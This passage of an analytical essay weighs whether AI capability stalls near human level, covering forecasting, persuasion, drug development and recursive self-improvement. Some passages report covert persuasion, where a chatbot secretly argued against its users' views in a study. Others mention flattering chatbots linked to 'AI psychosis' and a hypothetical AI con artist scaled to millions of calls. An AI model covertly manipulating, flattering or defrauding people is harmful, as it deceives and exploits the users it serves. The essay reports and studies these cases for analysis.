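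Read strictly, the forecasting prediction has held so far, because AI has caught up with teams of trained people but has not clearly passed them. The tournaments also cover much more than politics, including questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A steady lead over several rounds would be strong evidence against the prediction, particularly if it held on political questions alone. If each round has a standard error of 4.5 points, the average of four rounds has a standard error of 2.25 points, so a consistent five-point lead would be hard to attribute to chance.

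### What a ceiling in forecasting would prove

Alexander expects AI to be well beyond the best forecasters by mid-2027 if the trend continues. He usually disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan, but he has not found a decisive refutation of their prediction of a human-level ceiling, and he treats it as a test for other skills too. If AI levels off once it matches the best people, he writes, there may be something special about the human level.

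AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (July 2026) argues that forecasting is a bad test of whether AI is capped at human level. Its author had worked on a study of American football, baseball and film revenues, which found that prediction markets were only slightly more accurate than polls or very simple statistical models. The newsletter argues that most questions people care about are as hard to predict as next month's weather. Its author expects AI to become slightly better than people at forecasting in the next couple of years and, eventually, enormously better at most other things. A small lead in forecasting would not rule out superintelligence, just as nobody rules it out because no player can be better than another at Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck.

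This is a good objection to drawing broad conclusions from a plateau. If chance in the events stops forecasters from improving, it will stop any mind at the same point, so the plateau is no evidence of how well a machine could design a drug or a chip. A clear win for AI would be stronger evidence, because if programs pull far ahead of expert teams even in a field with so much luck, people were probably well below the limit in other fields too.

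Alexander had objected that evolution never selected people for accurate probability estimates, so there was no reason to think they had reached the best possible level. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025 that he had misread them, because they meant trained people with tools, not biology. They also denied that irreducible error is fixed, since better polls improve forecasts and AI research may teach people to forecast better. They claim that forecasting needs little computation, so experts with simple tools can get almost everything out of the available data.

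The reply makes the prediction more reasonable but harder to test. If AI discovers better methods and people learn them, human performance also rises, so the two can stay tied indefinitely even though AI is responsible for all the progress. It is easier to investigate whether experts get almost everything out of the data, since an AI system can read far more than a person can.

Alexander tried this on a small scale. He asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The forecaster cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on the question's exact meaning. One question proves very little, but the extra reading made no obvious difference here.

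The AI forecast took five minutes and cost $8, while Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters would need weeks and tens of thousands of dollars. For $8, people could get an expert forecast about almost any story in the news. Even if AI never becomes more accurate than the best people, it can match their accuracy on thousands of decisions that nobody would pay a team to study.

### Persuading people against their interests

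Kapoor and Narayanan also predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than humans at getting people to act against their own interests. This is a narrower claim than saying AI would be no better at changing minds, and they explained why the difference matters.

Kapoor and Narayanan's example was *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a 2024 study that tested how well AI could persuade people. Some participants only had to report whether they believed a claim, so they had nothing to lose. In another test, participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity without any pressure. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that such tests don't necessarily show whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous, a limitation the study also acknowledged.

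In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

These results show that the best human persuaders are not near a general limit on persuasion, since AI raised donations so much more effectively than they did. The results don't refute Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, which covers only persuading people to act against their own self-interest, because someone who gives to a good cause may be doing what they want to do. Kapoor and Narayanan set that condition more than a year before these results, so they did not add it in response to them.

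But they now need a different reason for the prediction. Their original reason, that people are close to the limit set by irreducible error, is wrong for ordinary persuasion. They could still argue that people become much harder to persuade when they have something to lose. That would be a claim about low returns to intelligence, just as being smarter helps little in getting an unwilling cat into its carrier.

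A November 2026 study by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla shows how much the circumstances of persuasion matter. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade moved opinion by 21 points.

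This is reassuring about slow, hidden manipulation, at least by the method in the experiment, but less so about open argument, where 21 points is a very large effect for one conversation. The experiment neither confirms nor refutes the prediction, because its main comparison was between two ways of using AI rather than between AI and a skilled person, and because holding a different view on economic policy is not the same as acting against one's interests.

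There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that persuasion is so different from chess. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) studies a persuader who chooses which facts to present from a list of true ones so that the listener reaches a certain conclusion. With 40 facts, there are about a trillion possible selections. The paper proves that the persuader's problem is NP-complete, so a selection that works is easy to check but can be very hard to find. Faster search could therefore help a machine find arguments that people miss.

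That result assumes the persuader knows how the listener will react to each selection. In practice, a persuader has to guess, and a wrong guess can end the conversation. The proof also concerns the hardest cases, and some persuasion is easier, since a con artist may need only one good story. The proof shows that extra computation could help with some persuasion, but it doesn't show that AI could persuade anyone of anything.

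Testing the prediction directly would be difficult because researchers can't ethically try to talk people out of their savings or into hurting themselves. The guide that Kapoor and Narayanan published in September 2025 mentions "AI psychosis" among the harmful effects of chatbots that flatter their users. Such cases suggest that a chatbot can contribute to serious harm, sometimes without anyone intending it. But they don't show that AI is better at this kind of persuasion than a skilled human manipulator, which is what the prediction denies.

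AI could also cause much more harm than human manipulators without being any more persuasive. Suppose one person in 10,000 would hand over their savings to a skilled con artist. A con artist who makes 50 calls a day would need 200 days, on average, to find a victim. An equally persuasive program making a million calls a day would find about 100 victims a day.

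## What extra intelligence is worth in drug development

A machine could out-think every scientist and still change little if scientific progress is limited by something other than thinking. Drug development is a good test of this claim because finding a drug takes a great deal of thought, but testing it in people takes years no matter how clever its designer was.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

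The marginal return to labour is how much more a business produces if it hires one more worker and changes nothing else. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposes asking the same question about intelligence. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so has an interest in the answer, gives the example of an air force, where hiring more pilots doesn't help much once every plane has one.

He lists five things that can limit progress as the planes do. Four resemble limits in DeepMind's table: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the unpredictability of chaotic systems and the laws of physics. Speed matters most when each experiment has to wait for the results of earlier ones. In particle physics, for example, theorists have plenty of ideas but too little accelerator data to choose between them. The fifth is people, who limit progress through laws, habits and the rules for clinical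 trials.

Amodei thinks these limits slow progress most at first. Later, a more intelligent researcher can get round some of them, for example by inventing cell tests to replace slower animal tests. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs in millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. This would go far beyond AGI. He guesses that it would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because too many experiments would have to work first time.

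Amodei is optimistic mainly because he thinks a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. They are mostly new tools, such as gene sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. A small number of researchers make them, often more than once, which suggests skill more than luck. Better equipment and more money may also explain these researchers' success, but Amodei points out that many of the successful projects began small and looked unpromising. He also thinks scientists could have made many of the discoveries years earlier.

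### From a molecule to a medicine

Researchers usually begin by choosing a target, such as a protein that plays a part in a disease. They look for a molecule that acts on it, and test the best ones in cells and animals. Whatever passes goes into trials in people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives these figures for the trials, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* collects:

| Phase | Participants | Main question | Length | Share that moves on |
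|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Is it better than the alternative, and safe in a large group? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplying the three shares gives 6% to 7%, so only about one drug in 15 that enters trials reaches an application for approval. The FDA's figure for phase 3 is lower than most; estimates above 50% are common and would raise the total to about one in eight. Together, the phases take two to six and a half years, not counting the gaps between them or the FDA's review.

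### What faster discovery saves

Suppose discovery takes 4 years, and clinical trials, including the gaps between them and the regulatory review, take 8. If AI makes discovery 100 times faster, that stage shrinks to about two weeks. The total falls from 12 years to 8.04, so patients wait about two-thirds as long.

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the same point about computers in 1967. According to what people now call Amdahl's law, if a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

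$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

Here *p* is 4/12, or one third. As *s* grows, *S* approaches 1.5 and never passes it.

| Discovery | Trials | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | none |
| 10 times faster | 8 years | 8.4 years | 1.43 times |
| 100 times faster | 8 years | 8.04 years | 1.49 times |
| Instant | 8 years | 8 years | 1.5 times |
| 4 years | 4 years | 8 years | 1.5 times |
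| 100 times faster | 4 years | 4.04 years | 3 times |
| 100 times faster | 1 year | 1.04 years | 11.5 times |

Speeding up discovery 100 times instead of 10 saves little more than four months. Halving the length of trials would save as much as making discovery instant. Amodei's tenfold speed-up, applied to a single drug, requires something close to the last row, where trials take about a year.

### Better candidates

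Amdahl's law limits how much faster a drug can be developed, but patients also benefit when more drugs work. If 100 candidates enter trials each year and 10% succeed, the result is 10 new drugs a year. If AI raises the success rate to 30%, the same number of trials produces 30 drugs a year, even if every stage takes as long as before. Instant discovery would bring each drug forward by four years, while tripling the success rate would add 20 drugs a year for as long as the higher rate lasts. The success rate can't exceed 100%, but reaching that limit would produce ten times as many drugs as today.

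Companies could also put more candidates into trials, but they would have to find enough participants. By round numbers from the FDA's ranges, testing 100 candidates takes about 65,000 participants and yields about six successes. Testing 10,000 would take about 6.5 million participants. Choosing better candidates would yield more successes without requiring so many participants.

How far thinking alone could raise the success rate depends on why drugs fail. Many fail because the target matters less in patients than it did in mice, or because they do harm that the animal tests missed. A better thinker might have predicted some of these failures from published results. Other failures depend on facts about the human body that nobody has measured until the trial. I know of no good estimate of how many failures are of each kind, and that split determines whether the success rate could reach 30%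 or only, say, 12%.

Better drugs would shorten the trials as well. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so companies need huge studies to detect any benefit. The statistics support him. For a standard comparison between a drug and a placebo, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

$$n = 16 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where δ is the drug's average benefit and σ measures how much patients differ from one another. If the benefit is a fifth of σ, each group needs 400 patients. If it is three times as large, 44 are enough. Amodei's example of what is possible is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months.

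That example makes the argument look a little stronger than it is. The virus was spreading fast, so trials with tens of thousands of volunteers produced results within months, and governments paid companies to run steps in parallel that they normally run in sequence. Safety testing also requires a minimum number of participants, however well the drug works. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, a company has to give the drug to about 3,000 people. And it could take decades to show that a treatment for ageing works, unless researchers find an early sign in the body that reliably predicts the outcome.

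### How AI-designed drugs have done

As of October 2026, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill on which the FDA is due to decide in early 2027. One developer dropped an earlier candidate in phase 1, and another candidate failed in phase 2a, a small early test of whether a treatment works. Rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine designed with AI for a disease that scars the lungs, did better in a phase 2a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025. Patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost about 20. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, so the result needs to be confirmed in a larger trial.

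These results are compatible with almost any view of AI. If 10% of candidates succeed, two picked at random will both fail 81% of the time, and if 30% succeed, both will still fail 49% of the time. Detecting a tripled success rate would take dozens of finished programmes. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, July 2026) still treated the most closely watched drugs as a source of future evidence.

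It is also hard to decide which drugs count as "AI-discovered", because there is no agreed standard for how much of the work AI must do. Nimbus, for example, discovered the psoriasis drug zasocitinib by combining machine learning with physics-based simulations. An approval next year would therefore be weak evidence about the value of machine intelligence.

The evidence from earlier stages is better. A binder is a small protein that binds tightly to a target, which is how many modern drugs work, and designing one from scratch has usually taken engineers months. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes a test in which Claude models chose where to bind, ran existing design programs and screened the results by themselves. In one mode they had 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of processor time. They produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets, and 22%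 to 35% of their designs bound, compared with a typical 10% to 15%.

AI roughly doubled a success rate and shortened the design work from months to days. Checking the designs in a laboratory still took weeks. But even a protein that binds perfectly to its target will fail in phase 2, like any other drug, if the target turns out not to matter in the disease.

### The enzyme that Claude found

Amodei's case depends more on new tools for biology than on individual drugs, and his company has tried to find such tools. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 23, 2026) announced a discovery that Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

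The scientists asked for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search, which covered 1.9 billion protein clusters and ran for 21.5 hours across 949 agent sessions without human input. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read. The best find came from a side investigation, when an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme noticed a repeating pattern. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting the pattern.

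The system is found in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and 3 to 21 evenly spaced copies of a stretch of DNA. The layout resembles CRISPR's, where the repeats separate short guides that direct the system to the DNA it cuts. Anthropic's laboratory found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so they probably do something, but nobody knows what. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active.

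It is also not certain that Claude made the discovery first. Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calls it "essentially the same finding" as his own unpublished work. He had kept drafts of his dissertation in a private Claude account. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) adds that Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin,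 noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute while Mestre's work is unpublished. If he is right, a good doctoral researcher could have made the discovery, and Claude's advantage was speed. The discovery would then be poor evidence of superhuman insight, but still evidence that a company can now run a very large search in less than a day.

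Other biologists object to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

The history of CRISPR supports this. Biologists first noticed the repeats in 1987, had a gene-editing tool in 2012 and saw regulators approve the first medicine based on it in 2023. If finding the pattern had taken two of those 36 years, an instant search would have saved less than 6% of the time. Amodei's argument concerns the 25 years before the tool, when he thinks people were slow to see what they had. Some of that time was lost to missed connections, but biologists also needed experiments to show that bacteria use the repeats as a memory of past infections,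 and then to find out which molecules do the cutting. The more of the 25 years those experiments took, the less time a cleverer biologist could have saved. Claude's enzyme is now roughly where CRISPR was in 1987, so how long it takes people and AI to find its function will be a small test of Amodei's view.

### Cowen and Mowshowitz

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that more intelligence is worth as much as Amodei thinks, although he quoted the passage about marginal returns on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). Cowen expects other things, such as energy and people's resistance to change, to hold back growth as intelligence becomes plentiful. In late 2024 he estimated that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. After 30 years, that would make the economy about 16% larger than it would be without AI.

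Economists can write this view as a formula. Let *X* stand for everything other than intelligence, *I* for intelligence, and *a* for the weight of *X*:

$$\text{output} = \frac{1}{a/X + (1 - a)/I}$$

With *X* fixed at 1 and *a* at two-thirds, this formula is Amdahl's law for the drug example, and output cannot exceed 1.5 however large *I* becomes. The ceiling exists because the formula treats intelligence as a poor substitute for everything else. Amodei claims that intelligence gradually gets around the other limits, which amounts to saying that it becomes a better substitute over time, and if it becomes good enough, the ceiling disappears.

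Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Cowen assumes there will be no superintelligence, because his growth estimate makes sense only if AI doesn't advance much beyond its current form. Mowshowitz had made a similar complaint about a January 2024 interview in which Cowen doubted that anyone could "turn up the dial on smarts" far enough for an AI system to unify general relativity with quantum mechanics, since "maybe the universe isn't that legible". Joy, an economics blogger who collected the exchange, reports that Mowshowitz read this as "superintelligence denialism", the belief that no mind can be much more intelligent than a very clever person except by running faster.

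Joy took Cowen more literally, to mean that parts of the universe may not make sense to our kind of intelligence. A commenter she quotes has a simpler doubt, that there may be endless ways to combine the two theories and we could identify the right one only with new data. Mowshowitz is arguing against a ceiling on intelligence, and AI's results in mathematics since then have made a low ceiling hard to defend. But mathematicians don't need measurements from the world, so those results don't address the commenter's point about data, which is also the main worry about drug development.

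In the worked example, Cowen's argument about bottlenecks is right about faster discovery, which can save at most four of the 12 years. But it doesn't by itself explain why AI would leave the success rate at 10%. For that he needs the other argument, that even a better mind couldn't understand the human body well enough to predict which drugs will work. That may be true of some diseases, but the FDA's figures can't establish it, because they record how often the drugs people choose fail, not how often the best possible choices would.

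Mowshowitz's complaint is fair against anyone who fixes both the success rate and the length of trials in advance, because doing so assumes that a superintelligence would choose no better drugs and design no better trials than today's companies do. It would then be only a faster version of the researchers we already have. But cells still take time to grow, and side effects still take time to appear. If trials still took 8 years, a perfect drug that a superintelligence designed today would not reach patients until the end of 2034. Even if Cowen were wrong about intelligence, his view of drug development would appear correct until then.

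## Whether AI can improve AI far beyond human level

Most experiments in AI research run on computers and finish within hours or weeks, whereas a drug trial has to wait for patients. A better AI system can also help to build its successor, unlike a new drug, which doesn't help anyone find the next one. If the successor is also better at AI research, the process can repeat. This is recursive self-improvement, the main route people propose from AGI to superintelligence.

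### Good's argument in steps

I. J. Good's argument of 1965 runs as follows:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind.

The process can start long before anyone builds such a machine, because AI only has to be useful in AI research. Ord calls it recursive self-improvement even while people still do almost all of the work.

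Step 4 needs an extra assumption, because whether there is an explosion depends on how quickly the gains from each new machine shrink. Suppose each machine designs a successor better than itself, but the gain halves every time, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on. No machine ever gets past 2.4 times the level of the first. If every gain is 10% instead, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as good as the first machine.

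The philosopher David Chalmers assumed that the gains from AI improving AI don't shrink, because the ability to design intelligent systems always grows at least in proportion to the designer's intelligence. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Some of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

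### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing fast through several orders of magnitude. A forecast of world population went wrong by assuming that fast growth would last. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to past population growth, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

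One reason growth might slow is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch go first. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one by the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but by 2014 this took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971.

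The chip figures are weaker evidence against Good's argument than they look. There were about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each one needed only about 14% more research effort than the one before. Companies had to hire the extra researchers, because better chips did not create more of them. If AI did the research, doubling computing power could double the number of researchers, far more than the 14% increase needed. Ideas would still get harder to find, but the number of researchers would grow faster than the number required.

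Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. By Amdahl's law, if nine-tenths of the work becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up only tenfold. New chip factories cost billions of dollars and take time to build, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These are good reasons to expect a limit, but Ord points out that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress at the human pace into each year.

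Thorstad also objects that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. Whether the gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them, as the Elo ratings showed. But he is right that 33 million times as many transistors have not made computers 33 million times as intelligent in any useful sense.

The version of the hypothesis Thorstad argues against is also very ambitious. Chalmers imagined a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad accepts that falling research productivity may not be a great obstacle to going "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Surpassing every human expert might take only a few such jumps. Most of his argument would then apply to progress after that point.

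### The growth equation

Economists have a standard way to state the disagreement. Let *A* be the ability of AI at some moment. Its rate of improvement is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

where *k* sets the overall speed and *r* measures how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. If *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the rate of improvement, and growth is exponential. If *r* is smaller, doubling *A* less than doubles the rate. If it is larger, growth gets so much faster that *A* becomes infinite at a definite date.

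For any *r* other than 1, and a starting value of 1, the solution is

$$A(t) = \left[1 + (1 - r)kt\right]^{1/(1 - r)}$$

With *k* equal to 1 per year, small differences in *r* have these effects:

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year, the highest and lowest figures differ by less than 25%. Measures of AI ability are much too rough to tell apart curves that close together, so Ord warns that measurements will hardly help to predict what happens next if *r* is anywhere near 1.

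The value of *r* comes from the economics of research. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, technology improves at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers produce only 1.4 times as much. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology improves. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers would improve technology by the same percentage every year. The larger β is, the faster that percentage falls.

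Now suppose AI does all the research, and let *A* be its efficiency, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. The research labour is then the computing power, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency:

$$L = CA$$

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

*A* now appears twice, once to the power λ and once to the power 1 − β, and multiplying the two adds the exponents. If computing power stays fixed, δC^λ is the constant *k*, and

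$$r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

Growth therefore accelerates towards infinity if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra AI researchers add more than the growing difficulty takes away. For example, *r* is 1.2 if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, and 0.8 if the two values are swapped.

In an example from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book that amounts to *r* = 2, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom assumed that past progress in computing had needed only constant research effort, which makes β zero. Thorstad corrects this using the 18-fold rise in research effort on chips. If λ is 1, that rise implies a β of about 0.19, which lowers *r* only to about 1.8.

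That estimate is for chips, and AI software may be quite different. It also assumes no delay between designing new chips and using them in data centres. Above all, it describes growth in the amount of AI labour, not in the intelligence of each worker. Ord calls this a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, but nobody has yet modelled that part properly.

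### Fast growth without infinity

Nobody expects AI's ability to become infinite in five years, so the equation must fail at some point. One reason, according to Ord, is that it treats every tiny improvement as if it immediately sped up research. In practice, a company has to design, train and start using a better system before it can help. The time this takes is the generation time.

If *r* = 2 and *k* = 1 per year in the equation, and improvements take effect instantly, *A* becomes infinite after one year. If they take effect only at the end of each year, *A* goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. That is far faster than exponential growth, but a fixed generation time limits the number of rounds in any period, so *A* stays finite at every date, however large the gain in each round.

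Rising growth rates therefore don't show that AI's capability will become infinite. If AI improved by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would be about 310 times as capable after a year, but its capability would still be finite at every later date.

Reaching infinity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they make the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point there have been infinitely many doublings.

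Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months. After four years, the speed has doubled five times, a 32-fold gain. From then on it grows 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast but ordinary exponential growth.

Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing technology can take decades, and designing a better way to train models takes months. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model, which gives it tools and instructions, may take seconds. But a model that only rewrites this software soon runs out of useful changes, because the model itself stays the same. The speed of progress then depends on the slower kinds of research.

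The rise could also stop altogether. Ord lists six possible ceilings:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can't predict chaotic systems.
- **Resources.** The solar system has one star's worth of energy, and reaching other stars is slow.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than some other design running on the same computers.
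- **Training data.** People have never written down much of what they know, and AI may be unable to learn some skills without it.
- **The starting point.** The first self-improving systems may have flaws that stop the process early.

Only the first of these is a limit on intelligence itself, and the others could stop AI well below that limit. So an intelligence explosion could happen and still stop not far above the level of the best humans, perhaps until somebody invented a different kind of chip or algorithm. Two companies that started with different systems might also end up at different levels.

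### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

In the autumn of 2026, outsiders got their first close look at how much AI speeds up AI research inside a leading company. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

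They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR's staff guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

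Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its staff found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Anthropic had given a slightly lower estimate publicly in August, when it announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the same document.

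Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Progress comes partly from bigger training runs, which AI hasn't sped up, so doubling the total means that algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to

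$$\sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing power}}$$

and labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find and arrives at roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff put the figure at about twelve in informal reports, though people are not very reliable judges of how much faster they work.

Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But an intelligence explosion requires the rate of progress to keep rising after AI has taken over AI research, and a doubled rate could be a one-off gain. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects automating AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if it never accelerated after that. So far, Anthropic's rate is no higher than such a one-off gain would produce.

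### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

A company with a million AI researchers could still have too few chips to test their ideas. In Cotra's formula, this shortage halves the effect of extra labour, so λ in the growth equation becomes λ/2. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, *r* falls from 1.2 to 0.9, and growth becomes slower than exponential instead of explosive.

Some economists take a stricter view, in which labour can hardly replace computing power at all, so the supply of chips limits how fast AI can progress. Davidson thinks the evidence from Anthropic rules this out, because progress has roughly doubled while computing power has kept growing at its usual rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) also reports that METR observed no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

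A milder bottleneck could still appear later, and Davidson always considered that more plausible. Under Cotra's formula, for instance, doubling the rate at which algorithms improve again would take another fourfold increase in labour. Some improvements may also work only in very large models, so finding them would require ever larger training runs. Davidson now considers an explosion more likely than before but far from inevitable.

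### How well AI chooses experiments

If computing power is scarce, researchers can make better use of it by picking good problems, designing informative experiments and interpreting the results well. They call this ability "research taste". A researcher who needs half as many experiments to reach the same result has, in effect, twice as much computing power.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this ability on eight problems in AI research, such as selecting data for training language models. The AI being tested proposed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate AI, kept the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt could use one powerful chip for at most 40 hours. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each problem under the same limits, and their best attempt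 became the standard for that problem.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard. To reach a score that took the best expert 40 hours of computing, the model would typically need about 17. The size of the lead is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

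These results show that models have become much quicker at finding solutions of a given quality, which looks like the start of an explosion. But the quality of the best solutions they can find has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

The models did not invent anything either. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' solutions by originality. Most used standard recipes or new combinations of published methods, and some changed a published method. None contained a component missing from the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. But the human experts also invented nothing in their 40 hours, so the test can't show whether people are better at inventing.

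Clear feedback made the problems easier. When the researchers hid how they scored the solutions to four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. The experts had the scores to guide them, so the model was at a disadvantage in this comparison.

The benchmark also gives the researcher a fixed problem, and choosing the problem is a large part of research. In a separate test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for random guessing.

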